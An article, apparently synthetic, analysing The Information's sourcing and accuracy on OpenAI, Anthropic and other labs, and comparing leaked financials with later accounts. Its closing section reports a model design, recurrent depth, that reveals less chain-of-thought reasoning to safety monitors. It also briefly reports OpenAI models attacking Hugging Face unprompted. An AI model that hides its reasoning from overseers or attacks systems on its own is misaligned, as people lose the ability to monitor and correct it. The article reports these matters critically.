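# The Information's reporting on AI labs: sourcing, accuracy and disputes

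## How The Information obtains and presents inside stories

The Information is an American subscription news site that covers the technology industry. Jessica Lessin founded it in December 2013, after eight years as a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Its stories on AI companies, especially OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), rely largely on anonymous sources and leaked documents. For years neither company published full accounts, so such stories supplied much of what outsiders knew about their revenue and losses.

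### Ownership, readers and reporters

Lessin owns the site outright and writes on its About page that it has no venture capital or corporate owners. Edmund Lee (2020) reported in the *New York Times* profile *Maybe Information Actually Doesn't Want to Be Free* that she started it with less than $1 million of her own money and that, by her account, it became profitable in 2016. A subscription cost $399 a year in 2016, when the *Columbia Journalism Review* described a newsroom that wanted fewer and deeper stories (Roush, 2016, *Inside Jessica Lessin's The Information*). The Information's subscription page lists the same price today, along with a $999 professional tier that includes databases and company organisation charts.

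At that price, the readers are mostly people who use the news at work. The site had about 45,000 paying subscribers in 2022, and Lessin has said that a third of subscribers work in financial services. Lee listed Jeff Bezos, Google and Goldman Sachs among the subscribers. These readers pay for what they can't get elsewhere, which gives the newsroom a strong commercial reason to pursue exclusives, including hostile ones. Reed Albergotti, a former reporter there, told Lee that his 2016 article about troubles at Google's Nest division brought in more than 600 new subscribers on its first day.

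Jessica Lessin's official biography, *About Jessica Lessin*, puts The Information's full-time staff at 80. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo, Amir Efrati, Aaron Holmes and Rocket Drew wrote the main stories on the publication's OpenAI page in July 2026, and Sri Muppidi has written many of the stories about AI companies' finances. The beats change hands often. Jemima McEvoy recently took on OpenAI, and the *New York Times* hired away Cory Weinberg, who had covered Anthropic since June, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. Drew came to journalism from a trading firm and from MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. Drew's staff biography lists a contact number for Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

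### What the attribution lines tell a reader

An unnamed source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. The article describes the source with a short phrase instead of a name, and that phrase is worth reading closely.

The most thinly sourced stories rely on a single person. For example, Muppidi (2025) reported in *Anthropic in Advanced Talks to Buy Developer Tool Startup in First Acquisition* that Anthropic was negotiating to buy Bun, a maker of software for running code, and attributed this to "a person with knowledge of the deal". On the day of publication, readers can't check who employs that person, or whether the person took part in the talks or heard about them from a colleague. They can only wait to see whether a deal follows.

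Two or three sources are better than one, but the count can mislead. Two days later The Information reported that Fluidstack, a cloud provider, was in talks to raise more than $700 million, citing "two people with knowledge of the deal". Only "one of the people" said that a fund started by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner might lead the round, so sources have to be counted separately for each claim. Two sources are also not always independent, since both may have read the same slide. The phrases used to describe sources differ in strength too. In October 2025 The Information cited "people with direct knowledge" for one story and "two people involved in the discussions" for another. "Involved" places the source in the negotiation, while "familiar with the matter" could describe someone who heard about it secondhand. The Information does not publish definitions of these terms.

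Leaked documents are stronger evidence. These are internal memos, forecasts or accounts that reach a reporter without the company's public consent. They have fixed wording and usually a date, and someone may later produce them, so a company runs a risk in denying them. In December 2025 Palazzolo and Woo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" over competition from Google, "according to an internal memo". Readers saw only the lines that the reporters chose, and the phrase doesn't make clear whether the reporters had the memo or heard someone read from it. A July 2026 story on ChatGPT's user numbers had an even vaguer attribution, "information the company has shared internally". An authentic document establishes only what the company wrote down, and a genuine internal forecast can still turn out badly wrong.

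Many stories mix these materials. For *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*, Efrati and Holmes based their own analysis on undisclosed financial data and information from people involved in the business, and they followed the estimate with "If we're right". The $5 billion figure was the reporters' inference, so it could have been wrong even if the data were sound. A story on the satellite company K2 Space cited people familiar with the matter and a corporate filing, which others can look up.

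Readers learn the most when a document is published in full. In March 2026 The Information directed viewers of its video programme to the complete text of a leaked memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Readers of the full text can compare the quoted lines with their context and see what the news story left out. They still have to trust that the text is authentic, unless the author acknowledges it.

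The paywall makes sourcing harder for non-subscribers to assess. The free opening of Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* (2026) credits its numbers to "the forecasts" without explaining who provided them or how the reporter came to see them.

The Information appears to have no public policy on unnamed sources or corrections. Its About page has neither, and Lessin's biography claims only "high standards for sourcing and reporting". The news agency Reuters does publish its rules. Its *Standards & Values* instructs journalists to weigh an unnamed source's "track record, position and motive", prefers two sources to one, and treats a story from a single anonymous source as an exception. The Information's editors may well apply equally strict rules, but outsiders have no published text to hold them to and cannot tell whether a single-source story passed a special test or was routine.

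### Why people leak

The word "motive" in the Reuters rules matters because people who leak confidential figures do so for a reason. *OpenAI on pace to make more than 1 billion in revenues*, a short August 2023 post on the technology site The Verge, jokingly made this point. The Information had cited one anonymous source with "direct knowledge" of OpenAI's revenue, and the post added "Wonder who!" after observing that the source wanted the figure in the industry press.

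Investors are one likely route by which companies' financial forecasts reach The Information. Companies raising money show their forecasts to many funds and bankers, who can pass them on, and a fund that already holds shares gains when a flattering number circulates. The forecasts themselves also tend to be flattering, because companies use them to persuade investors. In February 2025 The Information described projections that Anthropic had given to investors, with a base case of $12 billion in revenue for 2027 and a best case of $34.5 billion. Reuters used the best case in its headline, *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*.

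Companies can leak on purpose too. An unnamed executive can publicize a good figure or test the reaction to a plan, and the company can still disown it. Sellers have a particular reason to leak, because a report that a company is talking to potential buyers can attract more bidders. In November 2025 The Information reported that Veza, a security start-up, was having such talks at a price above $1 billion, and five days later that ServiceNow was in advanced talks to buy it. Neither story shows who talked to The Information.

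Employees see more of daily life inside a lab than anyone else. They may talk because a decision alarms them, because they have lost an argument, or because they are proud of their work. Their accounts tend to reflect one team's view, and people with a complaint have more reason to call a reporter than people without one. Rivals, suppliers and business partners know about deals from the other side, and may want a competitor to look slow or short of money.

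A source with any of these motives can still provide accurate information, as when a resentful employee hands over a genuine memo. Motive mostly distorts which memo or scenario a source shares, and when. A reporter can correct for this by seeking out people with opposing interests, and a claim attributed to "several people" is more credible when their interests conflict. Readers can almost never tell from the attribution line whether they do.

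### How a story travels

Most people learn of The Information's scoops second-hand, usually first through a short Reuters item with the outlet's name in the headline. One such item, Bipasha Dey's *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports* (2026), repeated the claim without confirming it and ended with the sentence "Reuters could not immediately verify the report." The version in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* included the higher revenue forecast but omitted the other half of The Information's headline, the delay in reaching positive cash flow.

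In March 2026, Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, had passed $25 billion, "according to a person familiar with the figure". The newsletter Ben's Bites listed the story as *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end* under the label "Sources", though the line it reproduced cites only one person. It also explained that OpenAI calculates the figure by multiplying the last four weeks' revenue by 12. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) cited the single source and said that the agency could not verify the report and that OpenAI had not immediately responded. *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, also cited the single source but did not mention the method, the lack of verification or OpenAI's lack of response.

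The Information's hedges also get lost when other outlets repeat its reporting. The Information originally wrote that OpenAI's losses "could rise as high as $14 billion in 2026", as quoted by M.G. Siegler on Spyglass. It based this estimate, which excluded stock compensation, on an analysis of data in documents it had viewed. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the documents "predict" that OpenAI is "set to bleed fully $14 billion". This presents an upper bound as the expected figure and the journalists' analysis as OpenAI's own prediction.

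Eventually, the outlet's name can be lost too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared its own extrapolation of the two companies' revenue with their internal expectations, which it attributed to "investor reporting". It gave Anthropic's projected growth for 2026 as fourfold or less, the same multiple as in The Information's January story. Repeating a claim adds no evidence unless someone does more reporting, though a reader who finds it in five places may think five organisations have checked it.

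### Closeness to the industry

Critics have long said that Lessin is too close to the people her site covers. Lee described the ties in detail. Lessin and her husband, Sam Lessin, have been friends with Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan since Harvard, and the couples attended each other's weddings. Sam Lessin made a fortune in Facebook stock when the company bought his start-up. Her father was a partner at TPG, a private equity firm with stakes in Uber and Airbnb. Zuckerberg came to The Information's launch party, where she joked that a $10,000 subscription would let the buyer kill one story. In 2008, while she was still at the *Journal*, the gossip site Valleywag attacked her for holidaying in Cyprus with people from the start-up scene. "These were not people I wrote about," she told Lee. "These were friends." Lee searched the archive and found that she had interviewed at least one of them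 for an article. Lessin replied that the two were not yet friends.

In response to the general charge, she told Lee that she is "very careful to draw lines around my personal life" and that the newsroom's culture centres on getting the most accurate story. The site's reporting on the venture capitalist Justin Caldbeck is evidence in her favour. In 2017 it published six women's accusations of sexual harassment against him, after men she respected had contacted her to suggest that the claims were overblown. Caldbeck resigned and his firm collapsed. The site's record on Facebook was more mixed. Lee credited the site with tough stories but thought that, as of 2020, it had taken only "smaller swipes" at the company.

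The Information's income from businesses raises a separate worry. It sells sponsorship of its events and runs labelled articles, which it calls Partner Content, on behalf of businesses. Its listing for AI Agenda Live, a conference scheduled for 23 September 2026 in San Francisco, named Palazzolo and Efrati as hosts and included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the speakers. The consultancy EY and the AI cloud company Nebius were presenting partners, and each had an executive on the list of speakers. Lessin acknowledges on the About page that the site does business with companies it covers, and writes that such deals "never affect coverage". She does not describe any mechanism that would let a reader test this, such as separation between editorial and business staff or a disclosure line on affected stories.

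For coverage of the AI labs, access looks like a bigger problem than sponsorship. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sponsored that conference, and The Information has run many stories unflattering to OpenAI. But the reporters who host a lab's executives on stage also need its staff to answer their messages. The likely harm from that dependence is that some stories never run, which readers cannot detect. The newsroom's culture has also drawn criticism. Lachlan Cartwright of the media newsletter Breaker reported that Lessin pressed employees to emulate "tech bro" culture. A Talking Biz News summary of his report attributes the claim to current and former staff but does not name them.

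### Three verdicts and a selection problem

A specific claim is confirmed if later public evidence supports it, contradicted if that evidence conflicts with it, and unresolved if the evidence does not settle the matter. Each verdict applies to a single claim rather than the whole article, so claims about the size of Fluidstack's funding round and the identity of its lead investor could receive different verdicts. A report on an internal forecast is confirmed when evidence shows that the company made that forecast, even if its actual revenue was different. A report that two firms are "in talks" is very hard to contradict because it can be true even if the talks later collapse. A company's denial leaves a claim unresolved if it does not say which stated fact is wrong.

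Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of The Information's scoops, so no overall accuracy rate is available. The cases in the following sections are a skewed sample because they are stories that became well known, after other media repeated them, a company responded or later documents covered the same subject. A minor exclusive about a product that never shipped is hard to check, and if it was wrong, probably no one reported the error.

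## Leaked finances compared with the accounts

The Information's reports of leaked finances can be compared with detailed accounts for Anthropic and OpenAI that came out in 2026. Anthropic's are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, which reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. OpenAI's accounts were themselves leaked. In June, Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published figures from the company's audited statements for 2024 and 2025. Zitron writes a newsletter and is one of the AI industry's most vocal critics. He shared the figures with the *Financial Times*, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the newspaper's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*.

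The table compares The Information's claims with these accounts and, in the last two rows, with the companies' own statements.

| What The Information reported | When | Later figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 revenue: $4.5bn expected | Jan 2026 | Nearly $4.6bn | Confirmed |
| Anthropic's 2024 revenue: $381m | Jan 2026 | About $380m, implied by twelvefold growth | Confirmed |
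| Anthropic's forecast for 2026 revenue: up to $18bn | Jan 2026 | $33.2bn in nine months | Forecast failed; report of it unresolved |
| OpenAI's 2024 loss: as much as $5bn | Mid-2024 | $8.78bn operating loss; $5.09bn net loss attributable to OpenAI | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's 2024 revenue: about $3.7bn, implied by a growth figure | Late 2025 | $3.7bn | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's 2025 revenue: $13.1bn | Feb 2026 | $13.07bn | Confirmed |
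| OpenAI's 2025 loss: $21.2bn expected | Jan 2026 | $20.92bn operating loss | Confirmed, if it meant the operating loss |
| OpenAI's gross margin: down from 40% to 33% | Feb 2026 | Up from 28% to 43%, calculated from the accounts | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's cash at the end of 2025: about $40bn | Feb 2026 | Almost half of just over $50bn in assets | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's revenue in early 2026: $5.7bn in the first quarter | 2026 | None yet | Unresolved |
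| ChatGPT missed its target of 1bn weekly users by the end of 2025 | Feb and Jul 2026 | "More than 900 million", by OpenAI's count | Unresolved, probably true |
| Microsoft units cut growth targets for some AI products | Dec 2025 | Microsoft denied cutting aggregate quotas | Unresolved |

### Anthropic's results and its forecast

Wallstreetcn's *Is it difficult to make money with AI?* (2026) summarised The Information's January story, in which Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, up from $381 million the year before. In September a Reuters reporter reviewed a draft of Anthropic's S-1. Its main figures, relayed in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), were revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times that of 2024. That implies roughly $380 million for 2024, so the draft supports both of The Information's figures.

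The losses are harder to compare because they are measured differently. Wallstreetcn gave Anthropic's expected 2025 loss as about $5.2 billion in EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax and the falling value of equipment. The draft gave an operating loss of $8.06 billion, but the gap doesn't reveal an error. Costs are easier to compare. Muppidi (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, reported that Anthropic expected to spend $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The January story gave $4.1 billion for training new models. The total is $6.8 billion, compared with $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in the draft. This is a decent match, since the draft's category may well cover more than training and inference.

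Anthropic's 2026 revenue far exceeded its forecast. Later in January The Information reported that Anthropic expected sales to quadruple in 2026 to as much as $18 billion and to reach $55 billion in 2027, as Dey wrote for Reuters. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. At that pace Anthropic would have passed its full-year forecast in July. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Bloomberg had reported $16.8 billion shortly before, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the nine-month total at $33.2 billion. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, well above the $55 billion forecast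 for 2027.

The forecast was badly wrong, but The Information may still have reported it accurately. The coverage of the S-1 doesn't mention the forecast, so that question remains unresolved. There is some indirect support in The Information's figures for 2025, which were also internal expectations when it published them and turned out to be right. The forecast was too low, whereas forecasts for investors are usually optimistic. Anyone who treated "as much as $18 billion" as a ceiling would have been wrong by almost half before the year was over.

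OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, have risen so quickly that earlier projections were out of date within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* compared three sets of projections that The Information had obtained over about a year. The expected burn for 2026 rose from about $8 billion to $17 billion and then to $25 billion. For 2027 it rose from about $20 billion to $57 billion.

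### OpenAI's revenue and losses

The Information's reporting on OpenAI has been most accurate on revenue. In February 2026, citing internal financial documents, it reported revenue of $13.1 billion for 2025, and the audited figure is $13.07 billion. An earlier story put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $4.3 billion, about 16% more than in all of 2024. That implies about $3.7 billion for 2024, which matches the audited figure. In October 2024, The Information had reported that revenue for the year could reach $4 billion, which was a little too optimistic.

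In mid-2024 The Information calculated that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion that year. The audited net loss attributable to OpenAI was $5.09 billion, but the close match probably owes a good deal to luck. According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI took in $3.7 billion and spent $12.48 billion, for an operating loss of $8.78 billion. Interest and other small items brought the net loss to $8.84 billion. The accounts assign $3.74 billion of this to "noncontrolling members", a term that normally refers to outside investors in a subsidiary, and the remaining $5.09 billion to OpenAI itself. Nothing suggests that the reporters were estimating the loss after that division.

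More likely they were estimating a loss before stock awards to employees. The Information's later estimate of up to $14 billion for 2026 excluded those awards, and the passage quoted by Siegler described it as "nearly triple this year's expected loss". A third of $14 billion is a little under $5 billion, so the two estimates seem to use the same measure. The audited operating loss should include stock awards, but Zitron didn't publish their amount for 2024, so no one can check this explanation by subtracting them.

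The choice of measure matters even more for 2025. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the January 2026 story, OpenAI expected a "pre-tax loss" of $21.2 billion, very close to the audited operating loss of $20.92 billion. The net loss was much larger, at $60.35 billion, and included a $41.55 billion charge because investors' rights to convert their stakes had become more valuable. The accounts attribute $38.53 billion of the net loss to OpenAI and the rest to other holders. A person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the loss was $8 billion without non-cash items, which matches the $8 billion of cash burn in The Information's February story. Reported 2025 losses of $8 billion, $21 billion, $39 billion and $60 billion could therefore all be correct. Similarly, in Anthropic's filing, $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from revaluing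 convertible notes.

The reported cash figure matches the accounts less well. According to The Decoder's summary of the February story, OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents. Zitron wrote that the audited accounts show just over $50 billion in total assets, almost half of it in cash, which would be less than $26 billion. The higher figure may include short-term investments that the accounts list separately, but this is a guess without the full balance sheet.

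### Two gross margins that move in opposite directions

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin had fallen from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of the 46% the company had hoped for. The audited accounts imply that it rose from 28% to 43%. The cost of revenue was $2.65 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculated the 28% and 43% figures soon after the leak.

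The Information's measure, which The Decoder calls "adjusted", includes the cost of serving users who don't pay. Wallstreetcn said this explicitly about the 46% forecast, and Muppidi's numbers support it for the actual margin of 33%. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, $4.5 billion of it for paying users and $3.9 billion for the rest. A 33% margin on $13.1 billion of revenue implies costs of about $8.8 billion, and inference for all users accounts for nearly all of that.

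The audited cost of revenue is smaller than this inference bill. If both numbers are right, OpenAI recorded some of its inference under another heading, probably sales and marketing, since a free chatbot can attract paying customers. The Information explained in a column on the coding company Cursor that some AI start-ups do this, and that it improves their gross margin without changing their total loss.

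Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, suspected the same of OpenAI before the audited accounts came out. They noticed that two of The Information's stories disagreed about its sales and marketing costs. One gave $300 million for 2024. A later one gave $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described this as nearly double the amount for all of 2024, which would make the 2024 figure at least $1 billion. They suggested that only the later story's figure included inference for free users. The audited accounts show $1.11 billion for 2024, which agrees with the later story, and $5.73 billion for 2025.

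A second difference would raise the audited costs. Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, 20% by most reports, and Sevilla and colleagues note that normal US accounting would count those payments as a cost of revenue. The 2025 figures can be reconciled on this basis. Inference for paying users ($4.5 billion) plus a fifth of revenue ($2.6 billion) comes to $7.1 billion, which leaves $0.4 billion of the audited costs for everything else.

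Two details count against this explanation. First, about half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, yet Microsoft's charges under sales and marketing were only $527 million. If $3.9 billion of free inference sits under that heading, other cloud companies must have supplied most of it. Second, The Information's margin implies direct costs about $1.3 billion above the audited figure in 2025, but about $0.4 billion below it in 2024. Moving free inference out of the audited costs would explain the 2025 gap but not the 2024 one. OpenAI has not published a reconciliation, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

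The Information's other reporting shows that it knew of both measures. It put the cost of revenue for the first half of 2025 at about $2.5 billion, on revenue of $4.3 billion, which gives a margin of 42%, almost the same as the audited one for the full year. It also reported a third measure, "compute margin", which subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. This had reached about 70% by October 2025, according to Muppidi, and Fortune (2025) describes it as an internal OpenAI figure. A margin of any of these three kinds is hard to interpret unless the story lists which costs were subtracted.

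Obsolete took the 43% as proof that OpenAI earns more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve, even with hundreds of millions of free users. The claim about free users is too strong if OpenAI books some of their inference as marketing. But The Information's stricter measure was also positive, at 33%, so OpenAI's revenue does, on average, cover the cost of running its models. Revenue falls far short of covering research and development, which cost $19.18 billion in 2025.

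### Zitron's challenge to the revenue figures

Seven months before he published the audited accounts, Zitron argued that the published revenue figures were far too high. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* relied on documents showing OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. If Microsoft gets 20% of OpenAI's revenue, multiplying the payments by five should give the total. Payments of $493.8 million in 2024 implied revenue of at least $2.47 billion, compared with the published $3.7 billion. For the first half of 2025, the method gave at least $2.27 billion, about half of what The Information had reported. Zitron called these figures minimums, but wrote that he could not see a path to $13 billion for 2025.

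He had challenged The Information on this point, but the accounts he later obtained show $13.07 billion, which confirms its reporting. He had also made a small error in working out 2024 revenue from The Information's growth figure. He subtracted 16% from $4.3 billion and got $3.612 billion, but he should have divided by 1.16, which gives $3.71 billion.

It is less clear why the multiplication failed. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* pointed out that the two companies pay each other under the agreement, so the documents may have shown payments after subtracting what Microsoft owed OpenAI. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, according to the audited accounts. Even if all of it had been subtracted in the first half of the year, that would explain only $1.5 billion of the $2 billion shortfall in implied revenue. The 20% deal may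 also have excluded some of OpenAI's income.

It is still unclear whether Zitron's cost figures are right. The same documents showed OpenAI spending $8.67 billion on inference at Microsoft in the first nine months of 2025, more than The Information later reported for the whole year across all suppliers. The audited accounts list $6.05 billion of Microsoft charges under cost of revenue and another $10.59 billion under research and development. Zitron thinks the second amount is mostly for training, but it could also include inference.

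### Missed targets and sales quotas

In April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets. OpenAI called the report "ridiculous", a denial that doesn't identify any factual error. The Information's reporting supports the *Journal* on one target, the number of ChatGPT users. In February it reported that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion that OpenAI wanted by the end of 2025. On 28 July it reported that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion, seven months late.

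OpenAI's public count fits this account. Tolomia (2026) noted in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that the company was still saying "more than 900 million" in the summer. The target is the least certain part of the account because it comes only from leaked information. If The Information reported the target correctly, OpenAI missed it.

OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue forecast by $100 million, according to The Decoder, while Tolomia cites a report that the internal target had been only $10 billion. Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, relays figures from The Information showing that OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and an adjusted operating margin of minus 122%, or a loss of about $7 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. No published accounts cover that quarter yet.

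Microsoft's dispute with The Information was more specific. On 3 December 2025, the site reported that several Microsoft divisions had lowered sales growth targets for certain AI products after many salespeople missed their goals. It cited two salespeople in Azure, Microsoft's cloud unit, and added that Microsoft rarely lowers quotas for specific products. *Microsoft lowers AI software sales quota as customers resist new products* (Singh, 2025) relayed the story for Reuters, and Microsoft's shares fell about 2% before the market opened. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets*, fewer than 20% of salespeople in one US unit had met a 50% growth target for Foundry, a platform for building AI agents, and another group's target had dropped from 100% to 50%.

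A Microsoft spokesperson replied the same day that "aggregate sales quotas for AI products have not been lowered" and said the company had told The Information so before publication. The spokesperson also accused the site of confusing growth with quotas, according to People Daily's *Microsoft denies report of lowering targets for AI software sales growth*.

The Information then changed its headline, according to investingLive's *Microsoft* (2025). The same article relayed CNBC's finding that Microsoft had lowered its expectations of how fast customers would spend on newer products such as agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft denies reports of lower AI sales targets* noted that Microsoft had not denied adjusting its growth expectations.

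The two statements are compatible, because a company can halve one sales group's growth target and keep its total quota for AI products unchanged, for instance by raising another group's target. Microsoft's denial is evidence against an across-the-board cut in AI quotas, and the new headline suggests that the editors saw a problem with the old one. The denial does not contradict the claims about the two groups, which nobody outside Microsoft has been able to check.

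## Reports on unreleased models and the companies' answers

Reports about unreleased AI models are harder to check than leaked financial figures, because no auditor examines a model and, even when it is released, its maker decides how much to disclose about how it works. A release can confirm a code name, a date or an ability, but rarely a claim about how the model was trained.

### Bard and ChatGPT's conversations

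In March 2023, The Information reported that a Google researcher had resigned after warning executives that the team behind Bard, Google's chatbot, was training it on conversations with ChatGPT. Users had posted those conversations on the website ShareGPT. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT."

Google denied a specific claim, so its denial carries more weight than a general complaint about the press. But The Information had also reported, from one source, that Google stopped using the data after the researcher's warning. Google's denial is in the present tense, so it could be true of the released chatbot even if the team had trained an earlier version on the conversations. No public evidence has settled the matter.

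### From Q* to o1

In November 2023, in the week that Sam Altman returned to OpenAI after the board had fired him, The Information reported that the company's researchers had made a breakthrough before his dismissal. It said that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had used the breakthrough to build a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve maths problems it had not seen before. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he replied that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak", which came close to confirming the report, since "leak" usually refers to real information.

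The project later took the code name Strawberry. On 10 September 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI would release Strawberry within two weeks and that it would spend 10 to 20 seconds thinking before it answered. The report was confirmed two days later, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

One of the people named in the 2023 story has since published an account that supports it. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up reasoning models. "Szymon and I spent that night at the office," he writes. The essay doesn't use the name Q*, but the people, the period and the type of research match the story. Reuters reported a more dramatic claim the same week, that researchers had written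 to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. That claim remains unresolved.

### The search product

The Information reported in February 2024 that OpenAI was developing a web search product. In May, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to announce a competitor to Google search the following Monday. Altman replied that Monday's announcement was "not gpt-5, not a search engine", and OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o, instead.

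His answer, "not a search engine," contradicted the launch date Reuters had reported, but it did not contradict The Information's claim that OpenAI was developing a search product. OpenAI released a prototype called SearchGPT within three months, in July, and added search to ChatGPT in October, which confirmed The Information's report.

### "Fake news" and "no wall"

Altman's best-known attack on a leak, "fake news out of control", was a reply to The Verge, though it is sometimes taken for a reply to The Information. The Verge had reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch a model code-named Orion by December. The phrase left unclear whether Altman was disputing Orion's existence, the date or something else. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters more specifically that the company had no plans to release a model with that code name in 2024. In February 2025, Altman wrote that Orion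 was the internal name for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month. The December date proved wrong, though OpenAI may have had such a plan in October and later dropped it.

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's had been over GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, and one employee said it might not be better at coding. The company was therefore putting more effort into other methods, such as the reasoning used in o1. Altman posted a few days later that "there is no wall".

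GPT-4.5 largely confirmed the report. Altman warned at its release that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much to send text to it as to GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service within five months. The report's doubt about coding was less well supported. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a score of 38%, against 31% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 61%, which fits the reported change of strategy.

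Altman's statement that "there is no wall" is compatible with all of this, because progress can slow without stopping and one method can take over from another. He was rejecting a stronger claim than The Information had made. The slowdown was also not a lasting limit. In his 2026 essay, Pachocki writes that AI keeps becoming more intelligent as companies scale it to larger computers, and he credits some of the recent gains to better pretraining, the stage of training that had disappointed with Orion.

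Altman gave another unspecific denial in February 2026, again to Reuters, which had reported that OpenAI was dissatisfied with some Nvidia chips and had looked for alternatives. He wrote that Nvidia made the best AI chips in the world and that he didn't get "where all this insanity is coming from". OpenAI could hold that view and still look for other suppliers, and it had announced a large contract with Cerebras, a rival chipmaker, weeks earlier.

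Vague denials like these, including the reply "ridiculous" to the report of missed targets, are weak evidence against a story. An executive who can point to a false statement has good reason to do so, since a specific correction is more persuasive than an insult. But a vague denial is not an admission either, because a company can have honest reasons to avoid specifics. Correcting one detail tends to confirm the others, and the company may want to keep its plans secret.

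### What The Information reported about Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* is the hardest case to judge. It appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its author, Amir Efrati, cited one "person with knowledge of Astra's development". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main passages. Efrati reported that OpenAI had improved Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, which would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their "thinking". He added that this was not necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more concerned about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further.

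A transformer, the standard kind of language model, passes text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does some computation and sends its results to the next. Each pass through the stack produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, and allows only a limited amount of computation. For a hard problem, the model writes out intermediate results and uses them as input for later passes. These written steps are its chain of thought.

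People and software can read the chain of thought and look for signs of deception or forbidden actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued that in a standard transformer any long series of reasoning steps has to pass through this text, so a model planning something complicated would have to write down at least part of the plan. The paper asked developers to measure and report how easily others could monitor their models. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was one of the paper's authors.

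With recurrent depth, the text passes through some of the same layers several times before the model writes anything. If a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, each token gets 100 layers' worth of computation, but the model takes up no more storage. The model can take more steps between written words, so it has less need to write notes to itself. Hashim (2026) explained in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the commercial attraction is better performance from a smaller and cheaper model.

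### The alarm and Pachocki's answer

Safety researchers reacted strongly, partly because in July several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in one investigation, wrote that Astra's reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless", according to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

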